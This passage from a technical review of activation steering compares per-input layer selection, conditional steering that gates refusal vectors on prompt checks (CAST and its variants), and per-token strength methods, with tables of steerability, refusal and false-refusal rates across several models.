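They tested the predictor with CAA and with Learn-to-Steer (L2S), a method that trains another small network to produce a different steering vector for each input. On new questions in the same format as the training questions, the average steerability was:

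| Vector | Llama, fixed layer | Llama, predicted layer | Qwen, fixed layer | Qwen, predicted layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | 1.26 | 1.50 | 1.49 | 1.68 |
| L2S | 2.10 | 2.36 | 1.89 | 2.07 |

With CAA, the predictor's gain was 19% in Llama, about a third of the 55% upper limit, and 12% in Qwen, about a seventh of the 86% upper limit. Adapting the vector to the input helped more than adapting the layer, since L2S at a fixed layer beat CAA at predicted layers in both models.

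The predictor picked the best layer only about 40% and 45% of the time on the two datasets for which the paper reports its accuracy. A near miss can still help, because steering each question at its second- or third-best layer beat the fixed layer on average, though steering at the fourth-best did not. Gadgil and colleagues used this to simplify the labels, assigning each question whichever of its top two or three layers was most often best across the whole dataset. This raised the CAA results slightly further, to 1.54 in Llama and 1.75 in Qwen.

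### Prompts that differ from the training data

A separate test used prompts unlike those the predictor had learned from. Gadgil and colleagues added a sentence to the system message or the user's message that either supported or opposed the behaviour, such as "You subscribe to the moral philosophy of deontology." They didn't retrain the predictor. With CAA, the average steerability was:

| Added sentence | Llama, fixed | Llama, predicted | Qwen, fixed | Qwen, predicted |
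|---|---|---|---|---|
| System message, supporting | 1.42 | 1.82 | 1.43 | 1.69 |
| System message, opposing | 1.50 | 1.90 | 1.14 | 1.47 |
| User message, supporting | 1.14 | 1.67 | 1.30 | 1.45 |
| User message, opposing | 1.03 | 1.17 | 0.94 | 1.15 |

The gains range from 12% to 47%. Most are larger than on the original prompts, possibly because the fixed layer, which was the best one for those prompts, suits the altered ones less well. In a few cases, steering at the fixed layer pushed the model the wrong way on average, and steering at the predicted layers corrected this. But the change in the prompts was mild. The behaviours and question format stayed the same, so the test doesn't show that a predictor would work for a behaviour it wasn't trained on.

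Gadgil and colleagues also tested longer answers, using TruthfulQA and a set of questions paired with a safer and a less safe response. They compared the total log-probability of a good written answer with that of a bad one. With CAA, using predicted layers instead of a fixed one raised steerability for safety from −0.05 to 0.86 in Llama and from 5.04 to 5.98 in Qwen. In Llama, the vector still shifted preference in the right direction on only 56% of the safety questions. The CAA results for truthfulness are hard to interpret because the paper gives the same averages for both models (0.715 with a fixed layer and 0.830 with predicted ones), which may be a copying error.

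### Ranking several layers for each input

The same predictor can choose more than one layer. With CAA on two-choice questions, steering at its top two choices raised steerability from 1.50 to 1.75 in Llama and from 1.68 to 2.09 in Qwen. Adding a third layer lowered steerability slightly. Each layer received the full coefficient, so some of the gain may come from more steering in total.

Nelwan and Wicaksono examined which layers to combine for each input, using the six traits and yes-or-no questions from their tests of fixed layer sets. For every test question, they tried all 4,960 sets of three layers and recorded how much each set raised the probability of the answer that matches the trait. Their main results exclude questions where the unsteered model already gave that answer a probability of at least 99%, because steering could barely raise it further. This removed 42% of the questions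 for Llama and 80% for Aya, leaving only 8 questions for one of Aya's traits.

They compared this exhaustive search with a much cheaper method, which steers one layer at a time and measures

m_ℓ(x) = P(target answer, steered at layer ℓ only) − P(target answer, unsteered)

It then combines the three layers with the largest m_ℓ for that question. This takes 32 runs per question instead of 4,960. It achieved 93% to 100% of the best possible gain on each trait in Llama and 68% to 98% in Aya.

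Both methods require the target answer, so neither can run on new inputs. Nelwan and Wicaksono therefore trained a network to predict the layer ranking from the prompt. It takes an embedding of the prompt, reduced to 25 numbers, and gives each of the 32 layers a score. It learns from the relative sizes of all 32 single-layer effects, whereas the network in "Where to Steer" learns only which layer ranked first.

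Steering the top three predicted layers at full strength achieved 93% of the best possible gain in Llama (95% interval 90% to 96%) and 66% in Aya (51% to 78%). The Aya figure is less certain because few questions were left. For two of Aya's traits, with 17 questions each, steering achieved only 54% and 24% of the best possible gain. With the same number of layers and the same coefficient, the network's layers beat LayerNavigator's fixed layers by an average of 10.3 percentage points in Llama and 14.7 in Aya.

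### Choosing how many layers to steer

A gate then decides how many of the ranked layers to use. It has to know which answer to steer towards, so a second classifier predicts from the same 25 numbers whether yes or no matches the trait. It was wrong in 3.4% of the test cases. The gate works as follows:

1. Steer the top-ranked layer and measure the probability of the predicted answer.
2. Add the next layer and measure again.
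3. Stop if the new layer adds less than 0.1 percentage points, or if yes and no together become much less likely, which suggests that the model is losing the answer format.
4. Use the number of layers that gave the predicted answer the highest probability, ignoring any setting that damaged the format.

The limit is five layers, or three if the unsteered model gives the predicted answer a probability below 0.5. Suppose the predicted answer is yes, and its probability is 0.30 without steering, 0.55 with one layer, 0.72 with two and 0.70 with three. The third layer lowers the probability, so the gate stops there and uses only the first two.

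The gate used an average of 2.6 layers in Llama and 1.8 in Aya, with about the same overall gain as always using three. Choosing which layers to use, and how many, took 76 milliseconds per prompt in Llama. A 200-token answer took 2.3% longer in total than with LayerNavigator's fixed layers.

### How much of the gain comes from choosing layers

The network's ranking could help because it reflects which layers suit a particular question, or only because it reflects whether the target answer is yes or no. Information about the target answer would help in choosing layers because the same vector can favour yes when added at some layers and no at others.

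Nelwan and Wicaksono tested this with a simpler method that uses only two fixed sets of three layers, one for questions where the target answer is yes and one for questions where it is no. For each trait, they chose both sets using the 200 training questions. For a new question, the classifier predicts the answer and the method uses the matching set. The table shows the average gain in the target answer's probability from steering three layers, across six traits and two steering strengths.

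| How the layers were chosen | Llama | Aya |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed set for all questions | 22.6 points | 13.4 points |
| Two fixed sets, one for each predicted answer | 25.9 points | 17.5 points |
| Trained ranking for each question | 26.3 points | 13.8 points |
| Best set for each question, found by exhaustive search | 28.1 points | 18.4 points |

In Llama, the two fixed sets did almost as well as the trained ranking on average. The ranking did better in only 4 of 12 comparisons in Llama and in none in Aya. When both methods used the gate, the two fixed sets matched or beat the ranking in 19 of 24 comparisons.

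One objection is that finding the two sets took 992,000 test runs for each combination of model, trait and strength, while training the ranking took 6,400. Nelwan and Wicaksono therefore repeated the comparison with the search for the two sets also limited to 6,400 runs. The fixed sets still did better in all 12 comparisons in Aya, but the ranking did better in 8 of 12 in Llama.

A single fixed set of layers achieves 81% of the best possible gain in Llama and 73% in Aya. In Llama, most of what the ranking adds beyond this comes from predicting the answer, and the ranking's remaining advantage is only 0.3 points. In Aya, the ranking adds almost nothing to a single fixed set, while choosing between two sets adds about 4 points. Choosing layers for each question helps, but most of the practical benefit comes from knowing which answer to aim for.

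Some of the differences between questions are real, though. Nelwan and Wicaksono also took the best layers for one question and used them on a different question with the same target answer. A question's own best layers worked better for every trait in both models, by 1.8 to 6.2 points in Llama and 4.4 to 9.8 in Aya. For the desire to maximise impact on the world, Llama gained 33 points with a question's own layers, 30 with layers from a question with the same target answer, and only 13 with layers from a question with the opposite one. The extra 3 points depend on the particular question, and the trained ranking captured little of that gain.

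The same explanation could apply to part of the gain in "Where to Steer". Eight of its 13 behaviours use only yes-or-no questions, and an embedding of the prompt may be enough to tell which answer is the target. Nelwan and Wicaksono didn't run the "Where to Steer" method, so its gains haven't been tested against this control. A direct test would compare its predictor with two fixed layers, one for each predicted answer. The results on longer answers are harder to explain this way, because those answers aren't just yes or no.

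### Why many sets work about equally well

Nelwan and Wicaksono found that Aya's useful layers, like Llama's, form a middle band with similar vectors (an average cosine similarity of 0.61 over layers 13 to 19, compared with 0.65 for Llama). One layer in the band can therefore often replace another. Combining individually strong layers often produced a different set than searching every set did, but in most cases the average gain over all questions differed by less than one percentage point.

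Two layers were enough for some questions. In a third of the best sets for Llama and 61% of those for Aya, one of the three layers was among the lowest in the model. That layer added only 0.02 points in Llama and 0.15 in Aya, compared with 8.0 and 7.3 points when the third layer was in the middle band.

*The Psychology of an AI Hacker* (2026) found a similarly broad band of layers on hacking tasks. A vector for calm raised the average share of subtasks solved at every layer tested between 12 and 24, though none of the gains was statistically significant. If many layers work about equally well, the best one for a given input can depend on tiny differences, and a predictor can pick a different layer with little effect on the results.

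### Reversed answers and broken text

With five layers, LayerNavigator's fixed sets turned 120 right answers wrong in 2,400 tests, about half as many as fixed sets chosen by ranking layers on their individual effects. Much of the damage was to answers that the unsteered model had given high probability. In 419 tests where the target answer was "no" and the unsteered model gave it a probability of at least 99%, steering a fixed set of three layers lowered that probability in 95.5% of cases and reversed the answer in 12.4%. The combined probability of "yes" and "no" stayed high, so the model was switching between the two answers rather than failing to answer in the yes/no format.

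When the target answer was known, steering each question at the layers with the largest single-layer gains turned no right answers wrong, with any number of layers from one to five. The trained system has to predict the target, so it can make mistakes. For its worst combination of model and trait, it turned about one right answer wrong per hundred questions.

Choosing better layers can't correct every answer. The unsteered model strongly favoured the wrong answer in 206 tests, and in 155 of these, none of the methods, including the exhaustive search, changed it.

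Too much steering also made the explanations much less fluent, mainly for Llama's desire to create allies. At full strength, that trait accounted for 915 of the 942 severe failures, in which perplexity rose by more than 100. Of those 915, 30 occurred with three layers steered, 261 with four and 624 with five. For the same trait, the gate reduced the trained system's severe failures from five to two, but also lowered its average gain from 15.9 to 10.6 points. For Llama's other five traits at full strength, the gate changed the average gain by less than half a point and didn't make the text more fluent.

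### The limits of two-choice questions

Nearly all this evidence comes from questions with two possible answers, which makes the answer unusually easy to predict. A classifier that predicts the target answer correctly 97% of the time could almost replace steering, since an operator could give the predicted answer directly. An open conversation usually has no single word to predict, so the two-set method would need another way to choose between its sets.

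A matching answer also doesn't show that the model expresses the trait in other ways, because it can answer yes and then explain that it has no such belief. Nelwan and Wicaksono used another language model to measure the share of explanations that were coherent, fitted the answer and endorsed the trait. In Llama, this share was 47.5% without steering, 64.0% with the trained ranking and 65.0% with LayerNavigator's fixed layers. In Aya, the shares were 34.4%, 44.9% and 41.0%, in the same order. The difference between the two steering methods wasn't statistically clear in either model, so the ranking's large advantage on yes-or-no answers may not carry over to what the model writes.

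The exhaustive search did worse on this measure, scoring 58.4% in Llama and 34.6% in Aya, almost the same as Aya without steering. One likely reason is that when the model already gave the target answer, the search often chose layers where steering had no effect, so the explanation didn't change either. The best layers for a one-word answer can therefore be a poor choice for longer text.

"Where to Steer" has a similar gap. GPT-5.5 judged the steered answers to be as fluent and coherent as the unsteered ones, but it did not rate whether they had become more truthful or safer.

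## Steering only when a prompt meets a condition

Changing the layer for each input still means steering every input, but for some behaviours the operator wants no steering on most prompts. Refusal is the clearest case, because a vector that makes a model refuse dangerous requests also makes it refuse ordinary ones. Conditional activation steering (CAST) checks each prompt and adds the vector only if the prompt meets a condition. Lee and colleagues released the method in 2024 and published it at a conference in 2025.

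### How the check works

CAST uses two vectors. The behaviour vector v changes what the model does, and the condition vector c only detects a kind of prompt. Lee and colleagues make both with PCA but from different examples. For the refusal vector, they take 100 everyday instructions from the Alpaca dataset and attach reply openings such as "Sorry I can't" or "Sure! Let me", which gives 10,000 contrasting pairs. They average the activations over the opening only. Both sides of a pair have the same instruction, so the vector mainly captures the difference between refusing and complying.

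The condition "harmful" is built by contrasting the activations for 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts with those for randomly chosen Alpaca instructions, averaged over every token of each prompt.

To check a new prompt, CAST takes the activation h at one layer and projects it onto c, which keeps only the part of h that lies along c. The score is the cosine similarity between h and that part:

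proj(h) = (h·c / c·c) c

s = cos(h, proj(h))

The score simplifies to the absolute value of cos(h, c). Suppose c is (0, 1). An activation of (20, 1) scores 1/√401, or 0.050, and an activation of (25, 1) scores 0.040. An activation of (25, −1) also scores 0.040, because the score is the same whether the activation points towards c or away from it. In practice, Lee and colleagues first apply the tanh function to the projection, which maps every entry to between −1 and 1, so the score only approximately equals the absolute value of cos(h, c).

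A threshold θ turns the score into a decision. In Hermes 2 Pro, a model built on Llama 3 8B, CAST works like this:

1. The model reads the whole prompt, and CAST computes the score at layer 7.
2. If the score is below 0.048, CAST switches steering on.
3. While the model writes its answer, CAST adds the refusal vectors at layers 15 and 17 to 24, with a coefficient of 1.7, for every token.
4. If the score is not below 0.048, the model writes the whole answer without steering.

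CAST checks the prompt only once, before answering, so the check adds almost nothing to the computation a long answer requires. But CAST can't correct a wrong result later. If the check misses a harmful prompt, steering stays off even when the answer turns out to be dangerous, and if it wrongly flags a harmless prompt, CAST steers the whole answer.

### Finding the layer, threshold and direction

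Lee and colleagues search for the direction of the comparison along with the layer and the threshold, because the direction varies between models. Harmful prompts score below the threshold in Hermes 2 Pro but above it in the smaller of the two Qwen 1.5 models they tested, where the comparison is made at layer 8 with a threshold of 0.031.

The search runs each training prompt through the model once and records its score at every candidate layer. Everything after that is arithmetic. With 16 layers, 100 thresholds and two directions, for example, there are 3,200 combinations to compare, and none of them needs another run of the model. The search keeps the combination with the highest F1 score:

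F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of harmful prompts that trigger steering, FP the number of harmless prompts that trigger it, and FN the number of harmful prompts that don't. If 900 of 1,000 harmful prompts and 50 of 1,000 harmless ones trigger steering, F1 is 1,800/1,950, or 0.92.

Lee and colleagues say they limited the search to the first half of the layers, although the layer they list for one model, Danube 3, is 15 of 24. Checking early, before the steered layers, lets steering start in the same pass through the model. For two of Bajwa and Poesio's concepts, the best layer for detection came after the steered layers, so checking there requires a second pass over the prompt.

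Thresholds don't carry over between models. Useful values lay between 0 and 0.1 for Hermes 2 Pro, while the best values for harmfulness lay between 0.4 and 0.6 for the Mistral 7B-based Zephyr. The operator separately chooses the refusal vector's coefficient and layers by hand.

### Tests on harmful and harmless prompts

Lee and colleagues tested CAST on seven models from 2023 and 2024, using 450 harmful prompts from Sorry-Bench, a refusal benchmark, and 500 harmless ones from Alpaca. The table shows refusal rates for three of the models.

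| Model | Harmful, unsteered | Harmful, always steered | Harmful, CAST | Harmless, unsteered | Harmless, always steered | Harmless, CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% | 98.0% | 83.3% | 1.0% | 91.8% | 2.4% |
| Qwen 1.5 Chat 1.8B | 45.8% | 100.0% | 90.7% | 0.0% | 96.4% | 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% | 93.3% | 86.2% | 5.2% | 89.6% | 6.0% |

For comparison, the unsteered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, whose developers trained it to refuse, refused 76.2% of the harmful prompts and 2.0% of the harmless ones.

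These refusal rates combine two things: how often the gate triggers, and how often the vector then produces a refusal. If F is the share of prompts that trigger the gate, then roughly

refusal rate with CAST = F × (rate when always steered) + (1 − F) × (rate when unsteered)

For Hermes 2 Pro, this gives an F of about 81% for harmful prompts and 1.5% for harmless ones. The estimate assumes that the prompts that trigger the gate are otherwise typical of their group. It suggests that most of the harmful prompts the model still answered had not triggered the gate, so a larger coefficient would hardly increase refusals. For Danube 3, the vector was the main limit, because even constant steering made the model refuse only 77.1% of harmful prompts.

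The way Lee and colleagues counted refusals probably inflates some of these figures. They counted an answer as a refusal if a trained classifier flagged it or if it contained any word or phrase from a list that included "sorry", "illegal" and "harm". An answer that gave dangerous instructions but warned that they were illegal would therefore count as a refusal.

The test of the gate was also fairly easy. The harmless prompts came from the same dataset as those used to build the condition vector, and most looked nothing like the harmful ones. One training pair contrasts a request for a misogynistic insult with a question about which continent Tunisia is in. A direction that responded to hostile language would separate the two prompts without representing harm.

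### When harmful prompts are rare

Nearly half of the test prompts were harmful, but the share may be far smaller in ordinary use. Suppose a service receives 10,000 prompts, 100 of them harmful, and Hermes 2 Pro refuses at the rates in the table.

| | Unsteered | With CAST |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts refused, of 100 | 19 | 83 |
| Harmless prompts refused, of 9,900 | 99 | 238 |
| Share of refusals that fall on harmless prompts | 84% | 74% |
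| Harmful prompts answered plus harmless ones refused | 180 | 254 |

CAST stops 64 more harmful prompts, but about three in four of the prompts it refuses are harmless. Harmless prompts outnumber harmful ones 99 to 1, so even a 2.4% error rate on them accounts for most of the refusals. Most refusals would be of harmful prompts only if those made up more than about 2.8% of the total.

The overall error rate is also misleading, because it treats answering a harmful prompt and refusing a harmless one as equally bad. It rises from 1.8% to 2.5% with CAST, so by this measure steering makes the model worse. A model that answered every prompt would do better than both, with an error rate of 1.0%, because it would be wrong only on the 100 harmful prompts. With these numbers, CAST improves on the unsteered model if answering a harmful prompt is more than about 2.2 times as bad as refusing a harmless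 one. Choosing a gate therefore requires the error rates on harmful and harmless prompts, an estimate of how common harmful prompts are, and a judgement about how bad each type of mistake is.

The false refusal rate is also uncertain. A rate of 2.4% is 12 prompts out of 500, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1.4% to 4.1%. In the example, about 140 to 410 harmless prompts would be refused.

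The F1 search has the same problem, because Lee and colleagues used equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. The gate in the earlier example triggered on 90% of harmful prompts and 5% of harmless ones, for an F1 of 0.92. With 99 harmless prompts for every harmful one, the same gate has an F1 of 0.26. A search on that mix would probably choose a stricter threshold, which would let more harmful prompts through but refuse far fewer harmless ones. An operator can do the same without collecting more data by weighting each harmless prompt more heavily in the search.

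### Combining and reversing conditions

An operator may want a model to refuse only requests on certain subjects. Lee and colleagues made condition vectors for five categories: sexual content, legal opinions, hate speech, crime planning and health advice. A language model rewrote 1,300 Alpaca instructions to fit each category while keeping a similar sentence structure. "Write three adjectives that describe a day" became "Write three actions for a heist" for crime planning and "Write three aspects of copyright law" for legal opinions. The similar structure makes a condition vector less likely to reflect the form of a request rather than its subject. To make each vector, they contrasted 700 prompts from its category with 3,500 from the other four categories and the original instructions.

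An "or" rule refuses a prompt if it meets any of several conditions:

refuse if (hate speech score passes its test) or (legal score passes its test)

Each condition has its own layer and threshold, and triggers either above or below that threshold. In Hermes 2 Pro, the hate speech check triggers above 0.029 at layer 7, and the legal check triggers below 0.021 at layer 4. The operator can add or remove a category without rebuilding the other vectors.

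Every added condition is another chance to refuse a harmless prompt by mistake. If each of k checks wrongly triggers on a share e of harmless prompts, and their mistakes are independent, the combined share is

1 − (1 − e)^k

If five checks each misjudge 2% of prompts, and their errors are independent, at least one check will be wrong on about 9.6% of prompts. The figure is lower if the checks tend to misjudge the same prompts, and reaches its maximum of 10% if they never do. An operator should therefore test the whole rule, since each check can look accurate alone.

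Reversing a comparison makes CAST act on exactly the prompts it would otherwise leave alone. A health assistant could use the rule "if the prompt is not about health, refuse", so the operator doesn't need a condition for every other subject. Lee and colleagues tested reversed rules on four categories they hadn't used to build the vectors, including gambling and malware, and the models refused prompts from these categories too.

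The reversal also changes the effect of each kind of mistake. If the health check detects 90% of health questions, the reversed rule refuses the other 10%, which the assistant is meant to answer. When most prompts are about health, these mistaken refusals could outnumber the correct ones.

Reversed rules worked better for some categories than for others. A model restricted to hate speech refused other subjects more reliably than one restricted to legal opinions. Lee and colleagues used a separate text-embedding model to measure how far each category's prompts were from the rest, and found that more distant categories were easier to isolate.

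CAST separates categories with one score and one threshold, so it makes mistakes wherever their scores overlap. Suppose the scores of two categories follow bell curves of equal width, and the threshold is halfway between their averages. If the averages are four standard deviations apart, CAST misclassifies 2.3% of each category. The error rate rises to 16% at two standard deviations and 31% at one. Legal questions can resemble questions about crime or finance, so their scores are likely to overlap more. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. Reducing both requires a better condition vector or a different layer.

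### Choosing the sign of steering

A condition can also determine the direction of steering. Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) applied this to logical reasoning in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*. They asked models whether a conclusion follows from two premises, regardless of whether it is believable. Models often get this wrong when the logically correct answer conflicts with common sense. For example, the argument "All students read; some readers are professors; therefore some students are professors" sounds reasonable but is invalid.

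The researchers built a steering vector from the difference between activations on correctly and incorrectly judged arguments. In Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B, no fixed coefficient improved their main measure, the ratio of accuracy to bias. Negative coefficients generally raised accuracy on valid arguments and lowered it on invalid ones, while positive coefficients did the opposite.

They therefore adapted CAST to choose the sign of the steering coefficient. The adapted version compares the activation with two condition vectors, one for valid arguments and one for invalid arguments. If the activation is closer to the "valid" vector, the coefficient is −α, and otherwise it is α. This version steers every prompt.

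Their variant, K-CAST, replaces the condition vectors with stored examples. It finds the k training arguments whose activations are most similar to the new argument's and takes the majority label. If k is 3 and the nearest arguments are valid, valid and invalid, K-CAST classifies the new argument as valid and uses −α. This helps when a class has several clusters. For instance, if valid arguments lay on both sides of the invalid ones, their average would fall among the invalid ones and be useless as a condition vector, but a valid argument's nearest neighbours would still be valid.

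| Model | Measure | Unsteered | CAST | K-CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Accuracy | 77.8% | 81.0% | 92.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Bias, in points | 17.5 | 15.7 | 4.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | Accuracy | 85.3% | 85.9% | 85.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | Bias, in points | 7.1 | 4.4 | 5.2 |

The bias figure is the average of two gaps in accuracy, one between believable and unbelievable arguments and the other between valid and invalid ones. K-CAST made a large difference in Llama but had no advantage over CAST in Qwen.

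However, K-CAST chooses the sign by predicting whether the argument is valid, which is the question the model is supposed to answer. Much of the gain in Llama may therefore come from the vote among neighbours, with steering only passing the result on to the output. Measuring the vote's accuracy without steering would test this. The training and test arguments also share a set of logical forms, so the nearest neighbours may have the same form and therefore the same answer. Valentino and colleagues tested steering on two other reasoning tasks, but with a fixed coefficient and different models.

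### Newer models and harder prompts

Later researchers have used CAST as a baseline for their own methods, and their results provide more evidence about how reliable its gate is. They had less reason than CAST's inventors to tune it carefully, so some of its failures in their tests may be due to poor settings.

Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-ΔΘ*, tested it on six models with Lee and colleagues' own five categories. These are the refusal rates for crime planning:

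| Model | Harmful, unsteered | Harmful, always steered | Harmful, CAST | Harmless, always steered | Harmless, CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 44.4% | 65.4% | 65.4% | 48.6% | 48.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 25.4% | 75.2% | 41.2% | 47.2% | 0.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.2% | 84.6% | 81.8% | 25.0% | 1.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 31.6% | 87.2% | 79.4% | 49.6% | 19.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34.8% | 90.2% | 78.4% | 68.0% | 19.4% |
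| Gemma 3 12B | 32.8% | 86.0% | 77.0% | 22.2% | 3.8% |

In Llama 3.1 8B, CAST did about as well as in the original tests. In the 1B model, CAST's refusal rates were identical to those of constant steering, which suggests that the gate triggered on every prompt. In the 3B model, the gate seems to have missed about two thirds of the harmful prompts. Unfamiliar data can't explain these failures, so anyone using CAST has to validate the gate separately for each model, even within one family.

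*PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test that includes harmless prompts resembling harmful ones. For each model, it starts with 50 harmful prompts that the model originally answered. A language model wrote 19 harmful variants of each prompt, such as paraphrases and translations, and ten harmless lookalikes. Five of the lookalikes keep the structure of the request and five reuse its alarming words. The last two columns below apply the earlier formula for F to the published rates.

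| Model | Harmful refused, CAST | Lookalikes refused, always steered | Lookalikes refused, CAST | Gate triggers on harmful (estimate) | Gate triggers on lookalikes (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 82.5% | 33.2% | 17.6% | 76% | 51% |
| Mistral 7B | 67.5% | 36.8% | 8.6% | 61% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.5% | 52.2% | 29.2% | 88% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 58.5% | 71.6% | 23.2% | 58% | 31% |

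Without steering, the four models refused at most 2.9% of the lookalikes. With CAST, Llama refused 29.2%, although its score on the MMLU knowledge test hardly changed. When Canesse and colleagues had a different language model write the variants, Llama refused 39.4% of them.

The likely reason is that Canesse and colleagues built the condition vector by contrasting harmful prompts with ordinary Alpaca instructions, as Lee and colleagues had. They chose the threshold using examples that included lookalikes, but a threshold can't separate prompts whose scores overlap. Llama mostly refused lookalikes that shared the structure of a harmful request, while Gemma mostly refused those that shared its words. Building the condition vector by contrasting harmful prompts with their lookalikes would be a more direct remedy.

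Llama 4 Scout, a much larger model, refused 5.4% of the lookalikes with CAST and 5.5% with constant steering, so the gate barely changed that rate. But the gate cut refusals of harmful prompts from 62.5% to 44.6%, which made it worse than having no gate.

A gate can look much better on prompts like those it was trained on. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) tested a different gate on harmless prompts with alarming wording. The model refused 86.0% of them with constant steering and 12.0% with the gate, the same rate as without steering. But those prompts came from the same source as the gate's training data, so the result is little evidence of how the gate would handle unfamiliar ones. In the same paper, only 9.5% of CAST's answers to harmful prompts were coherent, although its answers to harmless prompts, where steering stayed off, were unaffected.

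Conditions seem to work less well for behaviours that are hard to recognise from the prompt. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) used CAST to reduce toxic language. In Gemma 2 2B, prompts seldom met the condition, possibly because a harmless prompt can lead to a toxic answer, which a check on the prompt alone would miss. As a result, toxicity hardly fell, and raising the steering coefficient can't help on prompts that never meet the condition.

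*Don't Lose Focus* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) found the opposite problem when it applied CAST to Llama 3.1 8B for truthfulness and three traits, including the desire for power. On a scale from 1 to 4, CAST raised power-seeking only from 1.83 to 2.04, while applying CAA to every input raised it to 2.49. Yet accuracy on the GSM8K maths problems, averaged over the steering tasks, fell from 75.2% to 41.8%. For accuracy to fall that far, the gate must have triggered on at least a third of the maths problems on average, although they have nothing to do with power.

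Long conversations can dilute the signal from a harmful request if the condition check averages activations over the whole prompt, as Lee and colleagues do to build the condition vector. A request of 20 tokens after 380 tokens of harmless conversation makes up only 5% of that average. Using only the last token avoids this dilution. *ALTSTEER* (2026) uses the last token with a different gate, and tests it by placing a harmless question on the same topic, and the model's answer, before each harmful request. The gate triggered on 89.5% of the requests, compared with 93.0% without the earlier exchange. The drop is small, but one harmless exchange is a milder test than a long conversation that gradually becomes harmful. Gates that act at each token, as in *GAPS* (2026), can also respond to what the model has written since the prompt.

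## Adjusting the strength during generation

CAST checks the prompt once and then adds the same vectors at every token of the answer. Other methods adjust the strength at each token, often separately for each layer, and a few adjust it for individual dimensions of the activation. The aim is to steer strongly where the target behaviour is relevant and avoid affecting the rest of the answer.

### How prompting changes activations

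An instruction in the prompt already has an uneven effect of this kind. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, took answers that a model had written under an instruction, such as one to flatter the user, and ran the same answers through the model without the instruction. For every answer token and layer, they computed

Δ = h(with the instruction) − h(without it)

Δ is the steering the prompt effectively applied. If prompting worked like CAA, Δ would have about the same length at every token. In Llama-3.2-3B, Δ was long at some tokens, especially at sentence boundaries and points where the answer could go in different directions, and nearly zero at others.

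Some layers also added almost nothing to Δ except at the first few tokens of the question, and these alternated with layers that added a lot across the text. In 8 of 9 combinations of model and trait, the layer that earlier work had picked for steering was either the last layer with a large contribution or the one after it. This could become another low-compute way to predict a good layer, but so far it has been observed in only three models.

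Heyman and Vandeputte then built a steering method that imitates this pattern:

h′ = h + α · max(0, w·h + b) · z

Here z is the steering vector, and w and b turn the current activation into a strength for that token. Training adjusts all three so that the steered activations match the prompted ones. The table compares this method with a constant strength trained towards the same goal. It gives the average score for three traits (evil, sycophancy and hallucination) at a fixed coherence of 80 out of 100.

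| Model | One layer, constant | One layer, per token | All layers, constant | All layers, per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 79.3 | 91.1 | 98.9 | 98.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 98.8 | 98.9 | 99.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.6 | 83.3 | 96.1 | 96.8 |

Setting the strength per token raised scores by 10 to 12 points when steering one layer, but barely raised them when steering all layers. With all layers steered, scores were already near 100, which left little room to improve. Another reason may be that later layers redistribute a constant push by themselves. After such a push at layer 16 of Llama-3.2-3B, the changes at layer 26 had begun to resemble the uneven pattern that prompting produces.

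Steering along a single direction can't make a model follow every instruction. On format instructions from IFEval, prompting scored 85.7% in Gemma-2-9B and the best per-token steering method scored 71.9%, although the same method came within 4 points of prompting in three other models. Combining prompting and steering worked better than either alone, and adding one-layer, per-token steering to the prompt raised Gemma's score to 93.1%.

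### Scaling the push with a probe

*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (DSAS) uses a probe at each layer to decide how much of the push a token gets:

g = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ·h + b)))

h′ = (1 − g)·h + g·T(h)

T(h) is the activation after ordinary steering. If T adds the vector αv, the second line becomes h′ = h + gαv. With α = 2, steering adds 1.9v at a token with g = 0.95 and 0.1v at a token with g = 0.05.

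To reduce toxic language, the researchers train the probes on 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences. They average the activations over each sentence, because it's often unclear which tokens make a sentence toxic, and reduce them to five principal components to keep the probe from fitting noise. A probe that learns nothing outputs about 0.5 for every token, so every token is steered at about half strength.

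The table shows toxicity at the steering strength that lowered it most without raising Wikipedia perplexity by more than 5% or lowering MMLU accuracy by more than 3%, relative to the unsteered model.

| Model | Unsteered | CAST | CAA | CAA with DSAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 25.5% | 11.5% | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 18.5% | 14.1% | 4.5% | 3.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 29.4% | 11.1% | 14.2% | 9.8% |

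MMLU accuracy with DSAS was within 0.2 points of that with plain CAA, so the probe lowered toxicity further at about the same accuracy. However, each figure is the best point of a sweep, and Raj's retests suggest that some settings chosen this way would exceed the budget on new questions.

In a demonstration that steered a model away from bananas, the DSAS probe limited where steering damaged the text, but the steering was still destructive where it acted. Given the opening of a fairy tale, the model started writing about programming under uniform steering, while with DSAS it continued the tale, even at twice the strength. On a prompt about a monkey that eats bananas, the DSAS version of CAA avoided bananas, but the text drifted into talk of numbered files.

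### Learning the coefficient

A probe trained to detect toxicity doesn't necessarily give the strength that would work best. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, learn the strength directly. Their method, CLAS, keeps a fixed steering vector d at each layer and makes the coefficient a linear function of the current activation:

α = w·h + b

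h′ = h + αd

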